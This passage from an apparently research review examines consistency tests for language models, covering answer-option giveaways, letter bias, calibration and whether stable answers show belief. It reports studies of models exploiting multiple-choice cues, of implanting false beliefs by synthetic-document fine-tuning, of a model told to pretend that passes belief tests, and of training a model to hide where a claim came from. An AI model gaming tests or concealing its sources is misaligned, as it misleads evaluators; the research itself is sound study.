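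The same method found no leak in a set of Swiss law questions, where GPT-5.6 scored 22.8%. In that set, the statements appear in the question, and the options only refer to them, as in "i and iii". A consistency test could copy this format by moving the candidate names into the question. A model shown only the options would then score at chance, but the full prompt would still contain any giveaway among the names.

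### Do models use these cues when they can see the question?

A model that can guess the answer from the options alone doesn't necessarily do so when it is also given the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested this in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* with pairs of questions that have the same two options but different answers. For the options "the sun" and "rain", one question asks what some aerosols block and the other asks what increases moisture. A model that ignores the question can score no higher than 50%.

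They found 820 such questions by searching 7,611 existing ones for pairs in which each question's correct answer was a wrong option for the other. They then ranked 12 models on the full set and on the pairs. The two rankings agreed closely, with a Kendall's tau of 0.88 when the prompt included five sample questions and 0.91 when it included ten. No model's position dropped much, so none ranked high mainly because of cues in the options. But the rankings would also have held if all the models had relied on such cues to a similar degree. The models were early ones, such as LLaMA-2 and Falcon.

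Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, reach a less reassuring conclusion from 27 models and 15 tests. They compare a model's accuracy when it reasons with the options in view, $A_{MC}$, with its accuracy when it answers freely, $A_{FT}$. For questions with $k$ options, they define exploitation as

$$E=\left(A_{MC}-\frac1k\right)-A_{FT}\cdot\frac{k-1}{k}.$$

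$E$ is a model's accuracy with the options minus the accuracy it would get by keeping its correct free answers and guessing at random on the other questions. With four options, a model that answers 60% of questions correctly without seeing the options would reach 70% by guessing on the rest. If it actually scores 90% with the options, $E$ is 0.20.

Nearly every model had a positive $E$, and models that reason at length generally had the largest values. When a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them, picking the option closest to a freely computed answer explained only about 23% of cases. Harder distractors didn't reliably fix the problem. Two Mistral models extracted more from the options of MMLU-Pro than from those of MMLU, after adjusting for the number of options.

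The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Balepur and Rudinger's pairs detect a model that ignores the question. Raman and colleagues' measure includes every benefit of seeing the options, including some that depend on the question. For example, a model can solve an equation by substituting each option into it, or recognise a name that it failed to produce. In a test of stored facts, recognising the name is evidence of knowledge. Neither study measures how much convergence or a familiar name sways a model's choice when the question is present.

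*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed questions, reports that models score much higher on questions they can answer from the options alone. The models may be using the same cues whether or not they see the question, but those questions may also be easier.

### TruthfulQA and its revision

The history of TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, shows how hard it is to remove giveaways. Its original multiple-choice version listed one right answer and several wrong ones, some of which often paraphrased each other. Since only one option could be right, a model could rule out any options that paraphrased each other. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, calculated that simple rules like this could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy with the question hidden. When a language model applied the rules, it got about two-thirds right.

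The test's makers responded with a version that has one right and one wrong answer per question, similar in length and format where possible. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) reports that models' scores on the two versions were very highly correlated, and that nearly all models scored higher on the new one. Evans and colleagues infer from the higher scores that the old version's extra options hadn't helped, because a model that exploited them should have done better on the old version. But guessing alone gives 50% on the new version and only about 22% on the old one, so we would expect higher scores on the new version whether or not the extra options helped. The correlation is better evidence, though it mainly concerns how the models compare with each other.

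The revision also contains clues that give away the answers. Chandak and colleagues' trained model scored 83% on it without seeing the questions. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) used a basic classifier with six simple features of the answer's text, including its length, hedging and number of negations. It told true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, which fell to 62.5% without the negation count. According to the study's online summary, 25% of the true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Some of this difference is natural in a test about misconceptions, where the true answer is often "no".

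Namjoo and colleagues then removed the pairs that contributed most to the pattern. With 476 of the 790 pairs left, the classifier's accuracy was 52.2%, and 14 open models ranked in nearly the same order as before (a Spearman correlation of 0.915).

Stable rankings don't rule out giveaways that make every model's responses look more stable than they are. An examiner running a consistency test can check for these by training the classifier to tell responses from distractors by length, punctuation, capitals and similar features, then testing it on unseen questions. If it does better than chance, the options need rewriting.

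### Familiar names and familiar phrasing

Right answers also tend to be more common in text than wrong ones. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) give the example that Paris stands out among Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, whatever the question is. For each question, they searched Wikipedia for the five passages closest to all the options combined, then assigned each passage to the option it most resembled. They counted the option with the most passages as the most prevalent.

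On four sets of exam questions with human-written distractors, always choosing the most prevalent option beat guessing by 0.9 to 9.0 percentage points. The result depended heavily on the source of the distractors. In the set with the largest gain, this strategy scored 34.0% with the human distractors, 39.0% with distractors from Qwen3-80B and 19.4% with those from GPT-OSS-120B. Guessing would score 25%. The right answer was not consistently more prevalent in a broader collection of text that included forum threads and news. Zotos and colleagues measured what the strategy would score and didn't test whether language models follow it.

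In a consistency test, the difference in familiarity is probably larger. A model that guesses is likely to produce a well-known name, whereas random entries of the same type in a knowledge base are mostly obscure. For example, Solomon is far better known than Gopala III. An examiner could reduce this difference by choosing distractors that occur in text about as often as the model's response.

A model might also recognise its own phrasing. Ovcharov had Sonnet 4.6 write new distractors for 113 questions, then showed it the answer options without the questions. Sonnet picked the right answer 38.1% of the time, compared with 27.4% when people had written the distractors. It may have avoided options in its own wording, but the sample is too small to establish a difference. In TrustScore, the model's phrasing would identify its own response rather than the distractors, which is another reason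 to rewrite all the options in one format.

### Letter position and "none of the above"

Some models strongly prefer certain answer letters. The table shows how often five models chose each letter when Ovcharov's 8,128 questions were hidden.

| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 0% | 7% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2% | 59% | 29% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 20% | 30% | 42% |
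| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28% | 26% | 26% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 | 24% | 27% | 27% | 22% |

Such a habit can look like knowledge. If a model chooses letter $j$ with frequency $q_j$, and the right answer has that letter with frequency $g_j$, the habit alone earns an expected score of

$$\sum_j q_j\,g_j.$$

The right answer in these questions is A 29.0% of the time, B 24.5%, C 24.1% and D 22.3%. Llama chose A about 92% of the time, C 7% and D 1%. Choosing letters at those rates regardless of the question would score about 0.92 × 0.290 + 0.07 × 0.241 + 0.01 × 0.223, or 28.6%. Llama scored 29.2%, so it got almost no information from the options. Ovcharov found that, of 18 models that had taken no part in the filtering, only four beat the score expected from their own letter preferences by more than 3.1 points.

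A cleaner method puts the right answer in each position in turn. With the question hidden, Sonnet picked it 12.2% of the time at A and 65.0% at D. If a model ignores the content of the options, its four success rates are its preferences for the four letters. These add up to 100%, so they average 25% however uneven they are. Sonnet averaged 35.7%, and the extra 10.7 points must come from the content of the options. GPT-5.6, which has almost no letter preference, averaged 50.2%. Shuffling therefore removes the effect of position but leaves every other clue to the right answer in place.

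Changing the labels doesn't help much. Sonnet chose the first option 9% to 10% of the time whether the labels were Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or digits.

These preferences should matter less when a model can see the question and knows the answer, but they can still decide a close choice. With a model like Sonnet, a response would seem more stable than it is if it always appeared at D, and less stable if it always appeared at A. In a test of 20 questions with four named options, the examiner can put the response in each position five times. Ten rounds don't divide evenly among four positions, so eight or twelve would be better.

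The escape option introduces its own bias, because models can choose it too often or too rarely. Raman and colleagues replaced one option in every question with a statement that no other option was correct, which was true a quarter of the time. With the question hidden, reasoning models chose this option 55.8% of the time and other models 30.1%. In what they wrote, the reasoning models often treated the task as a trick question. With the question shown, models mostly chose the option too rarely. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 chose it in only 58% of the cases where it was correct, and avoided it in 94% of the cases where it wasn't. The smaller models in Song and Park's study also chose such an option too rarely.

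TrustScore always lists "None of the above" last, as option E, which confounds a model's bias for or against that phrase with its bias for or against the last letter. Raman and colleagues' wording, "No other option is correct", makes sense in any position, so it can be shuffled with the other options.

### A control experiment for a consistency test

An examiner can estimate the effect of these giveaways by running the same options under different conditions.

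| Condition | What changes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | Nothing | Stored facts and giveaways together |
| Hidden question | The examiner removes the question | How often the options alone lead to the response |
| Different question | Another option becomes the right answer | Whether the model's choice follows the question |
| Planted response | The distractors surround an answer that the model never gave | How strongly the construction favours the answer at its centre |

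Every option in TrustScore is a full sentence that repeats the question, so deleting the question isn't enough to hide it. Without the line "Who built the first temple for god in jerusalem?", the options still end in "built the first temple for god in jerusalem". The examiner also has to shorten them to "King Solomon", "Gopala III" and so on, and use the same short options in the ordinary test.

Suppose a model picks its own earlier response from five options 90% of the time in the ordinary test, and 60% of the time when the question is hidden. Guessing would give only 20%, so the model can often pick its response from the options alone, and the 90% score is much weaker evidence of consistent beliefs than it seems. But subtracting 60 from 90 would correct too much, since the model may have used stored facts to work out the missing question.

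Asking a different question with the same names avoids that difficulty. For example, the examiner can ask who founded the Egyptian city of Alexandria. A model that switches from Solomon to Alexander the Great has used the question to choose its answer. A model that stays with Solomon was probably choosing from the options alone, unless it can't answer the new question. The second question should therefore be one that the model can answer without seeing the options.

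As an example of a planted response, suppose the model's own answer is "a breaded chicken patty". The examiner plants "a breaded fish fillet" and offers it with "a grilled fish fillet", "a breaded veggie burger" and the model's own answer. The breaded fish fillet shares the most wording with the other options. A model that has stored its answer should still choose the patty, while one that chooses by shared wording should switch to the breaded fish fillet. To separate the effect of wording from any general tendency to pick fish, the examiner also needs to know how often the model picks "a breaded fish fillet" when it is an ordinary distractor. A second version leaves out the model's own answer, so the consistent choice is "none of the above".

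All conditions should use the same model settings and provider. In Ovcharov's repeat runs at temperature zero, Sonnet changed its answer letter on 1.6% of the questions and Haiku on none. But when Ovcharov ran the same prompts through a different provider, 6.7% of Sonnet's letters and 5.3% of Haiku's differed from the earlier run. Pinhanez and colleagues found that higher temperatures add more variation. A difference between two conditions therefore means little unless it is larger than the difference between two identical runs of the ordinary test.

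## Is an answer the model sticks to more likely to be true?

Answers that a model sticks to are more likely to be true on average, but the difference is moderate, and models also stick to many of their wrong answers. The studies below measure this by using questions with known answers or by having people grade the responses.

### TrustScore against human markers

To validate their test, Zheng and colleagues took 200 questions from each of five collections, which range from web searches and quiz-league trivia to questions about little-known subjects. FLAN-T5-XXL, LLaMA-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo each answered all 1,000. Two people marked the 3,000 answers as correct or incorrect. They agreed closely on a trial batch of fifty questions, with a kappa of 0.89.

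The table shows how strongly several automatic scores correlate with these marks, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Score | FLAN-T5 | LLaMA | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency alone | 0.313 | 0.133 | 0.353 |
| Fact check alone | 0.593 | 0.533 | 0.449 |
| Consistency and fact check | 0.613 | 0.539 | 0.484 |
| GPTScore, which compares the response with a reference answer | 0.610 | 0.575 | 0.453 |

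For the fact check, a program retrieves ten Wikipedia passages and GPT-3.5 judges whether they support the answer. The fact check contributes up to 0.8 to the combined score, and consistency up to 0.2. Zheng and colleagues chose these weights in advance, so other weights might do better. With these weights, adding consistency raises the fact check's correlation by only 0.006 to 0.035, so consistency is most useful when no source is available.

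Consistency did better than the other scores that use neither a reference answer nor retrieved evidence, but those were easy to beat, since they all correlated slightly negatively with the marks. For GPT-3.5, it also beat some scores that do use a reference answer, such as METEOR (0.106). These scores compare wording, and GPT-3.5's full sentences share few words with the short reference answers.

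Zheng and colleagues suggest that LLaMA's correlation is low because the model was not trained to follow instructions. Their later study of 26 models points to a more direct reason. When LLaMA chose from five options in that study, it picked its own correct responses only about 40% of the time. A model like that will fail most ten-round tests whether its answer is right or wrong.

The correlations also leave out the questions that at least one of the three models did not attempt. Leaving them out may have made the test look weaker, because a blank answer is wrong and a model is unlikely to keep choosing it.

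### What a correlation of 0.35 is worth

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, and 80% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones pass the consistency test. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a passing answer is correct:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.6\times0.8}{0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.5}=\frac{0.48}{0.68}\approx0.71.$$

In this example, passing raises the chance that an answer is correct from 60% to 71%, and failing lowers it to 37.5%. The correlation between passing and being correct is 0.32, almost the same as TrustScore's for FLAN-T5, and a correlation of 0.35 would be only slightly better. That is good enough for deciding which answers to check first, but 29 of every 100 answers that passed would still be wrong.

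### The same calculation for newer models

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, give real counts for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They took 800 questions from professional finance exams and a set of calculations based on financial tables. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, translating the text or rewording the wrong options. They made three versions of each kind of change and compared each model's answers to these with its answer to the original.

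| | Invented example | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the test | 60% | 91.3% |
| Correct answers that pass | 80% | 92.5% |
| Wrong answers that pass | 50% | 60.2% |
| Correct among answers that pass | 70.6% | 94.2% |
| Correct among answers that fail | 37.5% | 66.3% |
| Correlation | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The correlation is close to what Zheng and colleagues found for FLAN-T5 and GPT-3.5. For strong models, however, switching is much more informative than sticking to an answer. The newer models are right so often that sticking raises the probability that an answer is correct by only three percentage points, while switching lowers it by 25.

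Six in ten errors passed the consistency test. Zhang and colleagues argue that a stricter threshold wouldn't help, because raising it from 0.5 to 1 only lowers the share of stable errors among all observations from 7.2% to 5.05%. But the small drop is partly a result of how they score consistency. With four answers to a multiple-choice question, one different answer lowers the score from 1 to 0.59, with no possible score in between. Every threshold from 0.6 to 1 therefore requires four identical answers. None of their ten changes adds new wrong options, so a longer test with strong distractors might catch some of these errors.

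The share of errors that are stable depends heavily on the questions and the method. In Zhang and colleagues' data, it ranges from 48% for the easiest finance exam to 83% for the table calculations. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports 13.4% for models that produce text by gradually filling in a whole passage, but it used a stricter criterion: an answer had to be stable both within a run and across 20 runs.

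On hard questions, even an answer the model sticks to may be right only about half the time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports correlations of 0.20 to 0.59 between agreement among a model's repeated answers and correctness. The correlation was weakest for the most advanced model tested. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, that model was wrong 48% of the time even when its repeated answers mostly agreed.

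In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), consistent answers were more accurate than inconsistent ones for all four models, by 9 to 16 points, when a tolerant grader was used. A stricter grading program marked 52 of the 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently on a hard task as wrong. This is weak evidence that consistency is a bad sign on hard tasks, because the study defined hard tasks as those that the models mostly failed, and about 30% of the 52 answers were correct but worded differently.

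### Models that are steady when right are steady when wrong

All these comparisons are about which of a model's answers to trust. They don't imply that a more consistent model is more accurate.

When Zheng, Lapata and Pan included four sample questions in the prompt, all 26 models they tested kept their correct answers to the answerable questions more often than their wrong ones, though the difference was under three points for two models. But models that kept more of their correct answers also tended to keep more of their wrong ones. The correlation between the two rates was 0.81 without sample questions and 0.78 with four. It fell to 0.51 when two of the four samples had the answer "unsure".

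Mancoridis and Hitzig found a similar pattern in ten newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Models that judged their own outputs more consistently also repeated more medical mistakes from a set confirmed by physicians, even after allowing for their scores on medical exam questions. Within a single model, however, consistency on a medical concept didn't predict mistakes about it, so the evidence for the pattern comes from comparing only ten models.

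Larger models also stuck to their wrong answers more often. The table shows this for three generations of Meta's Llama models on the answerable questions. The last column is the share of wrong answers multiplied by how often the model kept them.

| Model | Kept when right | Kept when wrong | Share of answers wrong | Wrong and kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, 7B | 39.7% | 25.4% | 54.5% | 13.8% |
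| Llama 1, 65B | 82.4% | 58.4% | 39.8% | 23.2% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 67.1% | 41.5% | 54.6% | 22.7% |
| Llama 2, 70B | 85.1% | 62.1% | 38.2% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 85.9% | 57.4% | 49.3% | 28.3% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 92.0% | 75.5% | 33.7% | 25.4% |

Zheng, Lapata and Pan warn that larger models may produce more convincing misinformation because they stick to their errors. But larger models also make fewer errors, and for Llama 2 and Llama 3 the last column hardly changes with size. The larger models probably get right many of the questions that the smaller ones answered inconsistently, so a greater share of their remaining errors is stable.

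Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found the same thing without distractors. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 randomly sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models got larger, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

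### Should a model waver when it is wrong?

Zheng, Lapata and Pan make inconsistency in wrong answers one of their criteria for a reliable model. They reason that a model that has learned a fact puts most of its probability on one answer, while a model that hasn't spreads it over many. If every error came from missing knowledge, a model should change its wrong answers easily.

The argument works for guesses but not for false claims that a model has learned. Suppose the training text often names Sydney as the capital of Australia. The model may then put most of its probability on Sydney, as it would for a fact, so this false belief should pass the test. TrustScore was originally meant to check whether an answer matches what the model has stored, so passing Sydney is the right result. Marking the model down for it confuses whether the answer matches what is stored with whether what is stored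 is true.

The criterion makes more sense from a user's point of view, because an error that changes from one question to the next is easier to notice. But a model that answers "unsure" helps the user more than one that wavers between wrong answers, and the criterion gives no reason to prefer the wavering model.

The criterion is easier to defend on the unanswerable questions, since no training text could have supplied an answer. GPT-3.5 kept its invented answers no more often than expected from random guessing. The larger Llama 3 model kept 41.6% of its own, about twice the rate expected from guessing. Some of that excess could come from implausible distractors, which GPT-3.5 wrote, and some from a real preference for a typical birthplace or a common name.

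### Where stable errors come from

Tan and colleagues suggest that common misconceptions in the training text, or biases from later training, could cause self-consistent errors, but they tested neither explanation. The prompt can also cause these errors. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added a misleading passage to questions from a graduate economics exam. Models without a reasoning mode then gave the same wrong answer more consistently over five rounds, while models that reason by default became slightly less consistent.

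Methods that look for disagreement among a model's answers can't find self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues measured how well several methods separate wrong answers from correct ones using AUROC, the probability that a method rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. On science questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, a method based on variation in meaning scored 0.88 for inconsistent errors but 0.46 for self-consistent ones. The low score follows almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors, because they show no variation, while some correct answers do.

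Even the score of a classifier trained on the model's internal activity fell from 0.92 to 0.79. Adding a second classifier, trained on the internal activity of another model that had read the first model's answer, raised the score to 0.87. This helps because different models often make different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

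Other studies find much more overlap in models' wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same distractor 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model at 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that two models often agree when both are wrong, and that more accurate models agree more.

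The difference comes partly from what each study counted. Tan and colleagues used open questions and included cases in which the second model was right. The Colombian figure covers only models that were wrong, which had only a few wrong options to choose from. An especially tempting distractor would lead many of them to the same wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,264 items. If the two models' errors were independent, both should have been wrong on about 45 items. Both were wrong on 282, and on 159 of these both were also consistent. Some of this overlap is expected because hard questions are difficult for any model, so it doesn't prove that the two share misconceptions. Whatever its cause, the overlap makes one model less useful to an examiner for checking the other.

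### Agreement about things that don't exist

Models can even agree on answers to questions that have no true answer. In *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), 13 models wrote 8,840 multiple-choice questions about invented concepts in subjects such as physics, law and history, and marked one of the four options in each as correct. When the models answered each other's questions, and their own in a new session, they chose the marked option 54% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. They chose it 86% of the time when the model that wrote the question had first written a textbook paragraph about the concept, even though they could not see that paragraph when answering.

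Zhou and colleagues looked for simple explanations of the agreement. For most authors, the marked option was the longest in more than half of the questions based on a paragraph. For four open models, they also calculated which option was the most probable continuation of the question alone. Choosing that option would have matched the author about a third of the time on the direct questions and about half the time on the others. So giveaways account for part of the agreement but apparently not all of it. One of the researchers also tried to guess 340 answers and scored well below the models.

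This seems to conflict with GPT-3.5's near-random choices about invented people, but the questions differ. An invented person's name gives no clue to where that person got married, for example. When a question is about an invented physics concept and its four options are written to fit the concept's name, one option can sound more like a textbook than the rest. A model could then pass a consistency test, and a second model could confirm its answer, even though there is no correct answer.

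Adding an option that says the concept does not exist doesn't solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues added one as a fifth choice, and models picked it much less often than they recognised the underlying paragraph as fictional when asked directly. An examiner who suspects that a question has a false premise should therefore ask about the premise separately.

### Do distractors make a model's confidence more accurate?

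Instead of a pass or fail, an examiner may want a probability that an answer is right. A model is well calibrated if these probabilities match its accuracy. To compute the calibration error, researchers usually sort $n$ answers into groups by confidence and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\bigr|.$$

If 60 of 100 answers have an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 70%, and the other 40 have an average confidence of 65% and an accuracy of 60%, the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.17.

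In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) had nine models answer factual questions and state their confidence, first without options and then with the correct answer and three distractors. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| Questions | Accuracy without options | Accuracy with options | Error without options | Error with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (hard) | 35.1% | 73.4% | 0.450 | 0.037 |
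| FaVIQ (medium) | 56.2% | 81.4% | 0.315 | 0.036 |
| TriviaQA (easy) | 89.7% | 95.6% | 0.071 | 0.083 |

On the hard questions, the calibration error almost disappears when the model sees alternatives, but this may reflect higher accuracy rather than greater caution. The correct answer was always among the options, as the prompt guaranteed, so accuracy was bound to rise. If a model reported 80% confidence every time, a rise in accuracy from 35% to 73% would reduce its calibration error from 0.45 to 0.07 without making it any better at judging itself. In a consistency test, the correct answer may be missing, in which case this benefit would disappear.

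On the easy questions, GPT-4o's calibration got slightly worse. Chhikara attributes this to inflated confidence, but that can't be the whole explanation. With an accuracy of 95.6%, a model can be overconfident by at most 4.4 points on average, and the calibration error is 8.3 points. The rest must come from answers where the model was underconfident. The prompt may have encouraged this, because in its version for open questions, one sample answer gives only 91% confidence that Paris is the capital of France.

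Jawad and Caragea (2026), in *CaliDist*, put the distractors in the prompt instead of among the options. After a model has answered, their program asks again with an added claim such as "Wikipedia claims the answer is", followed by a different answer. Other versions ask whether the answer could be something else or insert a misleading sentence into the material itself. The program does this for every answer the model didn't choose, then computes how often and how confidently the model switched:

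$$\mu=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}[\tilde y_j\ne\hat y]\,P(\tilde y_j).$$

Here $\hat y$ is the original answer, $\tilde y_j$ is the answer after distractor $j$, and $P(\tilde y_j)$ is the model's confidence in it. If one of two distractors makes the model switch to an answer it gives with 90% confidence, $\mu$ is 0.45. The program also measures how far the average confidence moves, and multiplies the original confidence by a factor between 0 and 1 that is lower for less stable answers.

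Across seven sets of questions and six models, the average calibration error fell from 23% to 7%. But Jawad and Caragea fitted the factor to 200 questions with known answers, and fitting alone can greatly reduce the error. If a model is 99% confident in everything and right 60% of the time, multiplying every confidence by 0.61 brings the calibration error almost to zero without any distractors.

A better test of the distractors is whether they help to separate right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen3-8B, they raised the AUROC from 70.0% to 77.6% on everyday-knowledge questions and from 60.6% to 70.7% on sorting questions by topic. Agreement between repeated samples scored only 50.5% and 53.4%, so on these tasks, resistance to a misleading claim predicted correctness better than repetition did. However, most of the tasks involved classifying a text, and the models were small or dated from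 2024 and early 2025. The distractors also hardly improved calibration when GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash stated their confidence in words.

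## Does a consistent answer show that the model believes it?

A model can believe something false, so the finding that consistent answers are more often true doesn't settle whether the model believes them. Zheng and colleagues make no claim about belief as such, but they make two claims about parametric knowledge. Consistency is a necessary condition for a response to reflect it. And if a model kept its response through infinitely many checks, the response would be "genuinely rooted" in what it has stored. With $K$ for "the response reflects stored knowledge" and $C_n$ for "the model keeps the response through $n$ checks", the claims are

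$$K\Rightarrow C_n\ \text{ for every } n,\qquad\text{and}\qquad C_\infty\Rightarrow K.$$

Zheng and colleagues claim only that a response is more likely to be trustworthy if it passes after ten checks. Both claims are false if taken literally.

### Can a model drop an answer it has stored?

A model can switch answers for reasons unrelated to missing knowledge, such as a bias toward one letter or randomness in how it picks tokens. Suppose it has stored an answer but slips on 1% of questions, independently each time. Its probability of passing is 0.90 for ten questions, 0.37 for a hundred and 0.00004 for a thousand. To pass a ten-question test 95% of the time, it could slip at most once in about 195 questions. For a thousand-question test, the limit would be once in about 19,500. With unlimited questions, a model that slips at any fixed rate above zero is certain to fail. Passing an unlimited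 test is supposed to be sufficient to show belief, but it can't be necessary, because a model that believes the answer can still fail.

A model that always picks its most probable token makes no random slips, so unlimited checks would mean trying every possible set of options. Some of those sets would include "the son of David and Bathsheba", which also describes Solomon. A model that chose it would fail the test without having changed its view of who built the temple.

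The options can also carry information. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) mention a similar dispute in economics. In some experiments, people changed their choices when the experimenter described the same situation differently. Critics replied that the participants may have reasonably treated the wording as evidence. If three of the four names in the temple question were Roman emperors, a test-taker might infer that the question was about a Roman temple and drop Solomon. The test-taker could have believed the original answer, but not firmly enough to keep it after this hint. A switch is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the model had no stored answer.

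### Can a model keep an answer it doesn't believe?

More checks help rule out guessing, but they can't rule out a process that gives answers as consistently as memory does. Suppose a model habitually picks any option that contains "Solomon" when the question mentions Jerusalem. The table compares this habit with recalling a stored answer and with guessing among five options, again assuming independent choices.

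| Source of the choice | Keeps the answer each time | Passes 10 checks | Passes 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answer with occasional slips | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| Guess | 20% | 0.00001% | practically never |
| Habit | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model is 2.7 times as likely to pass 100 checks if it has the habit as it is if it has the stored answer, so passing a longer test would favour the habit as the explanation. If the habit counts as parametric knowledge because it is also stored in the weights, then the second claim means only that something in the weights makes the model pick this phrase. That is a much weaker claim than that the model has a belief about who built the temple.

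*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes an attempt to make Llama 3.3 70B believe that honey spoils quickly because of its high sugar content. The author checked for the belief with four tests from earlier work. Two were multiple-choice. MCQ Knowledge includes the false claim as an option but not the corrected version, while MCQ Distinguish includes both. The other two were open-ended.

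After training on 10,000 documents that treated the claim as true, the model scored between 48% and 78% on the four tests. The author then gave the original model a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) telling it to pretend the claim was true. It scored 100% on all four, so a high score on these tests does not by itself show that a model believes the claim.

When a response is false, TrustScore usually works like MCQ Knowledge, because the correct answer is rarely among the distractors. MCQ Knowledge is also the easiest of the four tests for a model that is only following its prompt. When the system prompt stated the honey claim without telling the model to pretend, the model did poorly on every test except MCQ Knowledge.

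In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) also told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend, using their own false facts. The model again did well on MCQ Distinguish and on open questions, but it did poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. In the honey experiment, by contrast, two additional prompts had almost no effect. One told the model that it had just been trained on something false, and the other stated the true fact. The results may differ because of how the prompts were worded. Slocum and colleagues' standard prompt for scrutinising reasoning tells the model to answer according to what it "actually" believes, which cancels an instruction to pretend.

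The post discusses the objection that any test can be fooled deliberately, just as someone could fool a pregnancy test by adding hormones to the sample. Models mostly answer direct questions honestly. This is a fair defence of an ordinary consistency test, in which nothing tells the model to pretend, but it fails once developers train a model to do well on the test.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to treat any claim inside a special tag in its prompt as something it already knew. They then rewarded it for acting as if the claim were true without naming the tag or the prompt as its source. They warn that this may have taught the model to stop mentioning the tag without changing what it believes. Rewarding a model for keeping its answers when distractors are present would create the same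 doubt about consistency scores.

Their data also point to a weakness of tests in which the model outputs only a letter. In one experiment, before any training, the model went along with the tagged claim in 30% of its responses. Most of these cited the prompt as their basis, and only 8% of all responses went along with the claim without citing the prompt. Single-letter answers would have made the two cases indistinguishable.

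### The same answer in other words

TrustScore repeats the question word for word and changes the options, while paraphrase tests reword the question. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) introduced ParaRel, which adds rewordings to LAMA's cloze sentences. The researchers had people check that the rewordings meant the same thing, since a model can answer two different questions differently without being inconsistent. Agreement was 95.5% on the intended paraphrases and 98.3% on control sentences with other meanings.

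A model is consistent on ParaRel if its answer stays the same across the rewordings. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) explains that this score uses only relations with one correct object per subject, so that a model can't switch between two correct answers. The model must also choose from the answers that the data contain for that relation. A paraphrase test like this therefore includes a weak distractor test, with the same list of alternatives for every fact in a relation.

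A model can answer consistently across paraphrases, as it can across distractors, without believing the answer. A model that completed every sentence about a birthplace with "London" would get a perfect score for consistency. The examiner also has to check that the answer changes with the subject, as with the control questions described earlier.

*RoParQ* (2025) applies paraphrasing to multiple-choice questions and to newer models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1. It measures how much accuracy varies between paraphrases, using the standard deviation $\sigma$, and converts the average into a score:

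$$\text{XParaCon}=-\log_2(\text{average }\sigma).$$

An average deviation of 0.25 gives a score of 2, and 0.125 gives 3, so halving the deviation adds one point. But a model that changes from one wrong answer to another has an accuracy of zero both times, so the switch doesn't affect this score. To test for belief, an examiner needs to compare the answers. The examiner could also reword the question each time, and repeat some wordings with the same distractors to find out which change caused a switch.

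### Drawing the consequences

Someone who believes that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F, should also expect bakeries to have stricter burn precautions and ovens that wear out sooner. Slocum and colleagues tested for such consequences by implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, each in three ways. They stated the fact in a convincing system prompt, directly edited the weights associated with it, or trained the model on tens of thousands of invented documents written as if the fact were true (synthetic document fine-tuning).

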